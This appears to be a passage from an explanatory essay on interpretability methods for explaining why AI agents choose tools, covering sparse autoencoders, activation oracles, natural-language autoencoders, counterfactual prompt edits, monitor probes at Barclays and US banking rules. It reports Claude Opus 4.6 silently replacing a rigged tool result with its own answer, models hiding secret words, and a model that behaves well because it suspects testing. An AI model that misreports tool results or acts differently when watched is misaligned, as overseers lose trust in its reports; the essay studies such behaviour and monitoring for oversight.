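ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The first line is the encoder. It computes the activation aᵢ of each feature i the way a linear probe would, with weights eᵢ and a constant cᵢ, but the function φ then turns low results into zero. Also unlike with a probe, nobody chose what the feature should detect. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the features' directions dᵢ as in a transcoder. Its output ĥ is the reconstruction, and the squared distance between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error.

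Training lowers this error while keeping few features active. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the state (1.3, 1.6) perfectly with 1.3 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second. It can also use 2 of the third feature alone, which gives (1.2, 1.6) and an error of 0.01. If each active feature adds a penalty of 0.05, the error and penalty total 0.10 with two features and 0.06 with one, so training pushes the SAE towards using the single feature.

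An SAE for Qwen3-8B, shared on Hugging Face as *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, has 65,536 features for hidden states of 4,096 numbers and uses about 80 features at a time. It explains about 80% of the variance, so its squared error is about 20% of the error from always guessing the average state. The unexplained part could include something that affects a tool call. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal features, lists public SAEs for several families of open-weight models, so a developer may not need to train one.

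### How features get labels

Training gives a feature a number but no name, so researchers usually label it by collecting the passages in which it is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. The label depends on which model they ask. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia shows the label "features and specifications of vehicles" from GPT-4o mini. The labels from two newer models cover only exterior styling, and one of them mentions grilles, lights and chrome trim. A passage about engine power would fit the first label but not the other two.

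A common test of a feature's label is whether it predicts which texts activate the feature. A stricter test, called fuzzing, is whether the label identifies the right tokens within a text. If a feature responds to the word "the" but its strongest examples all come from car magazines, the label "cars" might pass the first test and fail the second.

### Paired requests

Dataiku (2026), which sells AI software to businesses, released a toolkit called Kiji Inspector that uses an SAE to explain why agents pick particular tools. Hapke and Cardozo (2026), in *Explaining AI agent decisions with the kiji inspector*, describe six steps:

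1. A language model writes pairs of requests that share a topic but need different tools. One pair is "What is the latest version of Product X?", which requires reading a file, and "Set the latest version of Product X to v3.2.1", which requires writing one.
2. The agent's model processes each request, and the software saves the hidden state at the token where the model commits to a tool.
3. The developers train an SAE on the saved states without telling it which requests belong together or which tool is correct.
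4. They compare the features' activations across the pairs to find features associated with each tool.
5. A language model labels those features and writes a report.
6. Fuzzing checks the labels.

The requests cover five areas, including investment analysis, manufacturing and customer support, with 32 tools and 37 types of contrast. QCon AI's *Opening the Black Box*, which describes a talk by Hapke, reports more than 500,000 pairs. For Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, Hapke and Cardozo recommend reading layer 20, which they say best balances accurate reconstruction with information relevant to the decision.

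The pairs partly solve the problem Wu and colleagues had separating a request's topic from the choice of tool. A feature that detects software products should be about equally active for both requests about Product X, so the comparison would discard it. Training the SAE before using the pairs also keeps the developers' idea of a correct choice from shaping the features.

But the two requests differ in more than the tool they need. One is a question and the other is a command, and only the command contains a version number. A feature that detects commands would be more active for the command whether or not the model used it to choose a tool. Hapke also contrasts "look this up internally" with "search the web", but a feature that distinguishes such pairs may likewise detect only the wording.

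The contrastive step therefore shows that features accompany a choice, not that they produce it. Hapke and Cardozo say both that the features correlate with decisions and that they drove them, but this step supports only the first claim. They also compare their method to looking at a brain scan at the moment someone decides, and a scan has the same limitation.

Fuzzing tests whether a label describes what activates a feature, but a feature with a perfect label could still have no effect on the tool call. QCon AI nevertheless presents fuzzing as part of an evaluation that verifies causal mechanisms.

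Dataiku's *Kiji Inspector* (2026), the project's code page, also lists causal ablation experiments among its checks. Ablation means switching a feature off, as Gong and colleagues did with features that hold back tool calls. Doing this in the running model could show whether a feature affects the choice of tool. Hapke and Cardozo say their toolkit has revealed agents picking the right tool for the wrong reason, and confirming that requires a test like this.

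### A monitor built on features

Tatsat and Shater at Barclays used SAE features to monitor agents before they act. They used GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B with recorded runs from an NVIDIA dataset. At each decision point, they averaged the hidden states over the last 32 tokens at several layers and converted the averages into SAE features. They then trained one linear probe to predict whether the step needed a tool and another to predict whether the next call was low, medium or high risk.

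The first probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Gemma, where about half the steps needed a tool. Probes trained directly on the hidden states did better, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy so that an auditor can see which features led to a warning.

Accuracy was higher for risk, at 90.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 88.5% for Gemma. But most calls only looked something up, so a monitor that always answered "low" would have scored about 89% and 87%. The probe did identify 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS-20B and 61 of 89 for Gemma, all of which that monitor would have missed. Probes on the original hidden states were again more accurate, at 94.0% and 96.3%.

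In a trading task from another benchmark, the risk probe rated all five steps high-risk. Two of them only looked up an order and an account, which the researchers' scheme counts as low-risk. The probe may have detected that the conversation was about trading and accounts, regardless of what the next call would do.

The first probe has a different limitation as an explanation. Its training labels come from the recorded runs, so it learns whether a step needs a tool, not whether the monitored model will call one. When the researchers had GPT-OSS-20B act on test cases, it failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three-quarters of these missed calls, and in the main test it flagged about the same share of all steps that needed a tool. These similar rates suggest that the probe's reading hardly depends on whether the model goes on to make the call. The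 probe is therefore useful for catching missed calls, but it doesn't seem to explain why the model makes or misses them.

Tatsat and Shater illustrate the monitor with a conversation about company finances. The probe estimated the probability that a tool was needed at 0.85 for a request about upcoming share listings, 0.88 for one about Tesla's income statement, and 0.20 for a later step in the Tesla exchange. This fits their account that the score rises when the agent needs new data and falls afterwards.

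Some steps in the full list of 16 don't fit the simple pattern. The probe gave only 0.02 when the conversation turned to Emerson's income and cash flow, and 0.06 when it turned to IBM's financial ratios. These may not be errors, because the list doesn't give the correct answer for each step.

### What "numbers and numerical data" explains

The labels of the five most important features for predicting tool need in GPT-OSS-20B were:

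- mathematical expressions, numbers
- numbers and numerical data
- legal and formal language
- numerical values, sequences
- coordinates, measurements.

Gemma's top five features included ones labeled "high-freq common words, punctuation" and "nouns: projects, systems, structures". Tatsat and Shater treat the labels as brief aids to interpretation rather than as definitive names.

Suppose the monitor gave such a list for the bank assistant's web search, and the list included a feature for numbers. That feature might be active because the employee asked for a figure, because an earlier tool result contained many figures, or because the tool descriptions mention numerical IDs. Only the first is a sensible reason to call a tool, but it would favour the position database at least as much as the web, so it wouldn't explain the assistant's choice.

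The risk features have more specific labels. Gemma's five all refer to passwords, logins or account security. But the researchers assigned risk levels by keyword, and their high-risk group includes tools for changing passwords and registering users, so the features may reflect how the researchers defined risk more than any general concept of danger in the model. GPT-OSS-20B's list is harder to interpret because it includes a feature labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges".

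To test whether the top features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set them to zero and reran the probe for tool need on ten steps for each model. For GPT-OSS-20B, removing ten features reversed the probe's prediction at four of the ten steps and changed the predicted probability by 0.43 on average. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed one prediction. Removing random features had a negligible effect.

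This ablation changed the monitor's reading but did not alter the agent, which would have made the same call either way. A probe adds up weighted features, so deleting those with the most influence on the total will change its output. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave tests on the agent's actions to future work.

Their results also raise the question of whether an SAE suits this task. The full title of *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* continues "Not to Act on Known Concepts". Tool need and risk are known concepts, and a probe on the original hidden states detected them better than the SAE did. An SAE has a clearer advantage when the developer doesn't yet know what to look for. For example, it might reveal an unsuspected feature that is active whenever the assistant ignores the bank's database.

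### Questioning a hidden state

Instead of interpreting a list of features, a developer could ask a question about the hidden state and get an answer in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this. "Activations" is another name for the numbers in hidden states. The oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study, and its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add a saved hidden state v to the oracle's own state h, after scaling v to the same length:

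h′ = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about the instructions given to the original model, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words before or after the point the hidden state came from.

They then tested the oracles on models with secrets, including models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. The word was not in the text, so the oracle must have got some information from the hidden states.

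In ordinary use, this is harder to establish. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from a hidden state and answer from that text. If asked why the bank's assistant is about to search the web, an oracle might recover the words "exposure to Norvane Shipping" and answer that the user wants current information about a company, which anyone could have guessed from the log.

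Karvonen and colleagues also found that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty, because they weren't trained to express it. An oracle doesn't explain how its answer follows from the hidden state, so the developer still has an unexplained answer from a language model. None of the researchers' tests involved tool choices.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the state

A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by generating descriptions without a question. Their method has the same structure as an SAE, with a written description in place of the list of features. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to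 rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that keep this error small:

error = |h − reconstruction from the description of h|²

Both copies first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model might be representing at a given point in a text. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 30% to 40% of the variance in hidden states. Further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

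The researchers used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They had noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from tools. In one case, a user gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. It had been told that users couldn't see tool results and that it should report them accurately.

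The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer, 491, before it called the tool, then used that answer instead of the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and awareness of an error, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

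They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much SAE features affect a particular output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the original problem. Both this early calculation and the tool's result contributed to the model's final answer, but the early calculation contributed more.

This explanation is much better than "numbers and numerical data" because it shows why the model reported 491 rather than 492. Two different methods support it, and it concerns something the model's text didn't reveal. However, it covers only one run, and an attribution graph estimates effects instead of measuring them by changing the model. It also explains how the model used the tool's result but not why it called the tool. The simpler explanation for the call is that the user had asked for it.

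Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", although only about half of the attempts worked as intended. The bank's developer could similarly change "company news" to "the bank's own positions" in a description and see whether the assistant then queried the database.

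### Fluent descriptions with false details

An edit like this is worthwhile because the descriptions contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% about named things and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest looking for themes that recur at several neighbouring tokens, since these are more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, so the accuracy of claims about the model's reasoning is less certain.

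Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% explained by one that started from normal summaries. But only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version.

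This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word helps the reconstructor a great deal. The false claims may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to use. The experiment used one small, fairly old model and less training data than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, so the problem may be less severe in larger systems. Still, the experiment shows that a low reconstruction error is not enough to make a description trustworthy.

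The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every token in a run longer than about 10,000 tokens, so for a long task the developer would first have to choose which parts to examine.

### Following success and failure through a run

*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which an agent's run begins to go wrong. In one example, an agent has to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It starts sensibly by searching the shelves, then tries to open a drawer that doesn't exist. The final result shows that the run failed, but not which steps were good.

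To score a step, the researchers let the agent continue from that point many times and see how well those runs turn out. They then use conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging whether a new case is unusual compared with known cases:

p = (number of known cases at least as unusual + 1) ÷ (number of known cases + 1)

Suppose the method compares a step with 99 steps known to be successful, and only two of those are at least as unusual. Then p is 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03. If the cutoff is 0.05, the method excludes the step from the successful group. This cutoff wrongly excludes at most 5% of successful steps, provided that the new steps come from the same distribution as the known ones. That condition may not hold when an agent faces unfamiliar tasks.

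The researchers labelled steps in this way for a Llama-2-7B agent in two simulated environments, then trained linear probes to distinguish successful steps from failing ones using its hidden states. The probes were accurate across layers and points in the run. In preliminary tests, steering the agent towards the "success" direction improved its performance.

The statistical guarantee covers the labels, not the probes. "Failing" is also a broad concept. If a probe detected failure just as the bank's assistant chose to search the web, the developer would know which step to investigate, but not why the assistant made that choice. The developer could then examine the SAE features or written descriptions for that step alone, which would take less work than describing every step of a long run.

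### Reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs because the individual numbers inside a model seemed too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge part of this reasoning in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons, the individual units inside a model's feed-forward blocks, are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs, and they built a method for tracing a model's computations through neurons. Their finding fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's result that the transcoder features which reappear after retraining mostly match single neurons.

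Using neurons instead of SAE features would avoid reconstruction error, because neurons are part of the model, and neurons don't change when someone trains a new SAE. But Kiji Inspector and the Barclays monitor read the hidden states that pass between blocks, and results about neurons inside feed-forward blocks don't automatically apply there. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, considers feed-forward blocks fairly sparse and tractable already, but predicts that hidden states and attention will each need their own methods.

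Neurons also need labels, and a label such as "numbers" would be no more informative for a neuron than for an SAE feature. The bank's developer would still have to switch the neuron off and see whether the assistant queried the database instead.

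## How can one tell whether an explanation is right?

Suppose the bank's developer believes that the assistant searched the web because the description of `query_positions` doesn't mention exposure. Nobody has a record of the true cause, so the developer has to test what follows from the explanation. If the explanation is right, it should help an observer predict what the assistant would do in a changed situation, and changing the cause it names should change the assistant's choice.

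The two tests can disagree, because an explanation can predict well without identifying the cause. In a large comparison from August 2026, experiments with prompts often revealed why a model behaved oddly, while tools that read its hidden states did not improve predictions.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

*Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for odd behaviour in a language model and tests which changes to the prompt remove it. In one case, a model invented a file name for a tool call. Its system prompt contained a rule to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A developer could therefore fix this behaviour by changing one line, though someone who saw only the call might have blamed a general tendency to make things up.

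CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same in every later experiment.
3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
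4. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 for their evaluation.

One investigation concerned a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. With the names `upper` and `lower`, it appeared in about 57%. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference, which ruled out that code as the cause.

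A language model writes CHIVE's explanations, and some are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so the researchers rely on the measured results instead. From each investigation they take up to two edits that changed the behaviour and two that didn't, and turn each into a claim that the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims that fall in between.

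The gap reduces mistakes due to chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points even when the edit has no effect. Chance could easily produce a 15-point change, but almost certainly not a 50-point one.

The false claims are hard to dismiss, because the investigating agent thought each edit was worth testing. The researchers removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur when they repeated the experiment. For Gemma, this filtering and the balancing of true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 to 1,294.

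### Three internal tools against the transcript

The researchers used these claims to test three of the tools for interpreting hidden states: activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and SAEs. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. A tool that reveals why the model behaved as it did should make these estimates more accurate.

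None of them did. The table gives the AUROC for claims about Gemma with three different predictors:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The tools did not help with claims about Qwen3-8B either, whether or not that model reasoned before answering. Allowing more consultations made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each tool's prompts and settings.

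The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but not a causal link between them. The researchers checked the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and found the link explicitly stated for only three (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already see in the transcript.

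In one failure, a user asked Gemma what goals people set on Twitch, a video streaming service, without naming a channel. Gemma called the right tool but filled in the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. When the researchers changed that default, Gemma stopped filling in "xqc", so it had been copying the default. The autoencoder's descriptions instead mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. Given these descriptions, the predictor lowered its probability for the correct claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

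The tools also helped in some cases. In one, Gemma wrongly explained an oddity in a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated that phrase at every token of the explanation and contained nothing about the surrounding code. The predictor inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake if given the snippet alone. It raised its probability of that outcome from 0.25 to 0.72, and the prediction was correct. Over the whole set, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

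### What the comparison leaves open

The predictors could read hidden states but not change them. The researchers excluded steering and activation patching because altering a model is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. The comparison is therefore not evidence against the steering experiments by Gong and colleagues or Wu and colleagues.

It also provides little evidence about agents. Only about 9% of the prompts in the main collection came from sources with system prompts or tools, and the rest came from ordinary chatbot conversations. The researchers didn't report results for tool choices separately.

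The same kinds of tools have helped when researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model. For instance, Karvonen and colleagues sometimes recovered a secret word with activation oracles, and the word stood out because it was nowhere in the text. In CHIVE's cases, however, the cause is usually in the prompt, and the tool has to distinguish it from everything else there. The bank's problem is like CHIVE's cases, since the tool descriptions, their order and the employee's wording are all visible.

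In their blog post about the results, the researchers note that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simpler than those Anthropic investigates before releasing a model. Internal tools may be more useful when no clean edit to the prompt is possible. In a comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one author gives the example of a model that avoids causing harm because it suspects it is being tested. To check this with a prompt, researchers would have to build a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is difficult. The same author considers the comparison fair and sees its result as a reason to trust internal tools less. In the blog post, the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools only as "suggestive evidence".

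Even if the tools cannot confirm an explanation, they might suggest one that nobody had thought of. The researchers examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had apparently done this. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator and reported its own answer, 491. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. For the calculator case, both models put the right explanation first in all ten attempts. The descriptions may have helped, since the researchers already knew the answers when they wrote them. Still, a developer can ask a language model for hypotheses with little effort before examining any hidden states.

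### Training a model to predict itself

The claims can also serve as training data. The researchers showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own transcripts and trained them to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour.

The training also worked on planted hints, which it had not included. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 9% of those where it hadn't. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts.

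Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models often described specific experiments and confidently reported incorrect results.

A model can make accurate predictions without special knowledge of itself. To test for such knowledge, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, then repeated the comparison with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted as well as the model the claims were about. This conflicts with the results of Li and colleagues, who found that a model had an advantage in describing itself when they trained the same two models to report the effect of a hint. The researchers suggest that this advantage may take much more training to appear when the questions are more varied.

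*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) offers newer evidence for an advantage. It adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trains it to answer questions about the model's behavior in its usual assistant role. Some of the training questions come from the CHIVE method. On tests for problems such as lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data.

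That gap probably overstates what the observer gains from sharing the assistant's parameters. An outside model without this training scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone, so the two trained outside models were unusually weak comparisons. The researchers also leave open whether the observer reports on internal states or has only learned to predict behaviour. The tests used yes-or-no questions, none of them about why the model chose a tool.

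### Features that a random baseline can match

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They got this result because their statistics did not correct for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining AI models produce similar false discoveries. In its demonstration, a probe could partly distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the hidden states of a language model with random parameters. The model had learned nothing about reviews, but its hidden states still reflected differences between the texts.

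Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built versions in which part of what an SAE normally learns, such as the directions of its features, was fixed at random starting values or kept close to them. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features, these versions should do much worse than normal SAEs. But they scored 0.87 against the normal SAEs' 0.90 for how well labels described features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model.

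One of the restricted versions was not entirely random, because it could still move each direction up to about 37 degrees from its random start. Even so, the results show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

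The labels can be wrong too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Testing labels this way is easy and would expose some bad ones in a report on an agent's choice. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends strengthening and weakening a feature by several amounts before naming it, because a label may describe only when the feature is active.

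Methods that describe a model's hidden states in words need to be compared with what the model can answer from the original text alone. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods of this kind on questions about facts such as a country's currency. For Llama 3.1 8B, one method answered 64% correctly and the other 38%. The same model also answered 64% correctly when given only the original text and the question. Success on such questions therefore doesn't show that a method has revealed anything beyond the text.

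### How controls change a conclusion

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) show how much a text-only comparison can matter when interpreting a probe of an agent's decision. Their agent, built on Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe on its hidden states predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the conversation reached 0.631, so the hidden states added very little. For a version trained to decide without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 and the text-only classifier 0.621, so the hidden states contained a decision that the text did not reveal.

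They also found a problem with cutting reasoning short to test whether it matters: much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. Cutting the reasoning short changed many of the agent's decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The content of the reasoning had a modest effect of its own.

Shuffling labels can expose another kind of mistake. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own hidden states, which the original researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels used to train the probe behind the task. The probe still defined a direction in the model's hidden states, but that direction was unrelated to the meaning of the texts. The models' accuracy fell almost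 to the level of always giving the most common answer, so they had probably been relying on the texts' meaning in the original experiment.

Researchers often use a random direction as the control for steering, but one random direction is not enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by about 7 to 8 percentage points at the higher strengths. Even if a direction has a larger effect than a random one, that effect may not be specific to the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared the direction for a task with other directions of the same length. In a Qwen model, the task's direction had an effect of 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three other non-random directions had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. In a Llama model, the task's direction had a much more specific effect, at 0.824, while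 none of the others exceeded 0.085.

An explanation should also still hold when the list of tools changes. Wu and colleagues built their tool vectors with one list, then removed five tools or added five new ones. In two small models, the old vectors still switched the model's choice of tool in 18 to 20 of the 20 sampled pairs. But with 150 tools, steering produced the exact target name in only 20% to 25% of cases. It usually failed because another tool's name began with the same word.

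The bank's developer could apply these controls to the explanation about the missing word "exposure":

- Ask another model to predict the assistant's choices from the request and tool list alone. A probe or a set of features adds something only if it predicts better than this.
- If steering makes the assistant query the database, try several random directions of the same length, and the direction for an unrelated tool. None of them should work as well.
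- Retrain any probe with the labels "web" and "database" randomly shuffled. If it still predicts the real choices on new requests, there is a fault in the test.
- Try the explanation on a tool that played no part in forming it. If a missing word matters, adding the word "limit" to a vague description of `query_limits` should make the assistant use that tool more often for questions about limits.
- Run the original and edited prompts at least 30 times each. A fall in web searches from 27 runs to 23 could easily be chance.

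## Why does the decision process matter in finance, manufacturing and healthcare?

The bank could skip such tests and check only whether the assistant's answers are right. Some people, especially in finance, manufacturing and healthcare, give three reasons why this isn't enough: a correct answer can come from a process that will fail next time, some actions can't be undone, and an early mistake can affect every later step. These reasons are sound, but there is often an easier remedy than explaining the agent's choice, and critics argue that explanations can make people worse at catching errors.

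### When a correct result is not enough

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts that one model produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of death. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Following the rule and sending them home would have deprived them of that care. A neural network made more accurate predictions, but the researchers decided against using it because they couldn't see what similar patterns it had learned.

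The asthma rule fitted the records of past patients, so testing it on those records would not have exposed its flaw. The rule would have failed only when hospitals acted on it.

An agent can likewise get a right answer from the wrong source. If the bank had published its exposure to Norvane the day before, the web search would have returned the correct figure, and a tester who looked only at answers would have missed the problem. The choice of source still matters because the web and the database will differ on other days. A tester who suspects this flaw can often check for it without an explanation from the agent, by testing companies whose debts no newspaper has covered, for example, but a flaw that nobody suspects is harder to find.

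Some actions, such as a payment or a trade, are hard or impossible to reverse, so an explanation afterwards comes too late to prevent a mistake. A tool call is only text until the surrounding software runs it, so a developer can hold every payment until a person approves it, even without knowing why the agent proposed it. That person still has to judge whether the payment is right, and an accurate reason would help.

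The argument about early mistakes rests partly on how error rates compound. If a task takes 20 decisions, each with a 99% chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per decision, it succeeds 36% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers. In practice, an agent that gets an error message can often try something else. The dangerous mistakes are those that look like successes, such as a paragraph about Norvane with figures for the wrong lenders.

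### Stopping a bank's agent before it acts

Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, argue that a bank needs to read an agent's internal state before each action. In their view, experiments with prompts reveal only correlations, evaluations score only outputs, and logs are available only after the agent has acted. They propose using their monitor's readings to decide whether to allow an action, send it for review, run it in an isolated environment or block it. For example, the system could pause an agent when its hidden states suggest that it needs a tool but it has not planned a call, or ask for approval when the next call looks high-risk.

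This case is weaker for calls the agent does make. Tatsat and Shater defined high-risk calls by keywords, so ordinary software could apply much the same definition after the agent writes a call and before it runs. A list of dangerous tools is also easier to audit than a probe.

The monitor would be more useful when the agent fails to call a tool, because then there is no text to intercept. If the bank's assistant answered a question about Norvane from memory, the monitor's reading that a tool was needed might be the only warning.

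Tatsat and Shater also rate monitors by their value to auditors, using their own qualitative judgement. They rate logs low, a probe on the original hidden states medium, and their own method, whose features have readable labels, high. An auditor tracing the source of a figure in a credit memo would probably learn more from the log.

US bank supervisors do not currently ask for any of this. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or breaks rules because a model is wrong or misused. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more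 than $30 billion in assets.

For the models it covers, the guidance describes checking whether a model's design is sound as well as comparing its outputs with what happened. A statistical credit score can fall under the guidance even though an agent's decision to look up that score does not. The agencies said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these tools in the meantime.

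### What a refused borrower is owed in the United States

Suppose a lender uses an agent to assess loan applications. To check whether an applicant's income will continue, the agent can read the bank transactions she has shared or search the web for her employer. It searches the web, finds that a company with the same name is closing, and treats her income as unlikely to last, so the lender refuses the loan.

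The applicant needs to know enough to correct the mistake. The lender's compliance staff need to know whether other applicants had the same problem, and its developer needs to know why the agent chose the web.

US law protects the applicant under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. As Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, the lender must respond within 30 days of a completed application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her how to request them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered", as quoted in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for the regulation.

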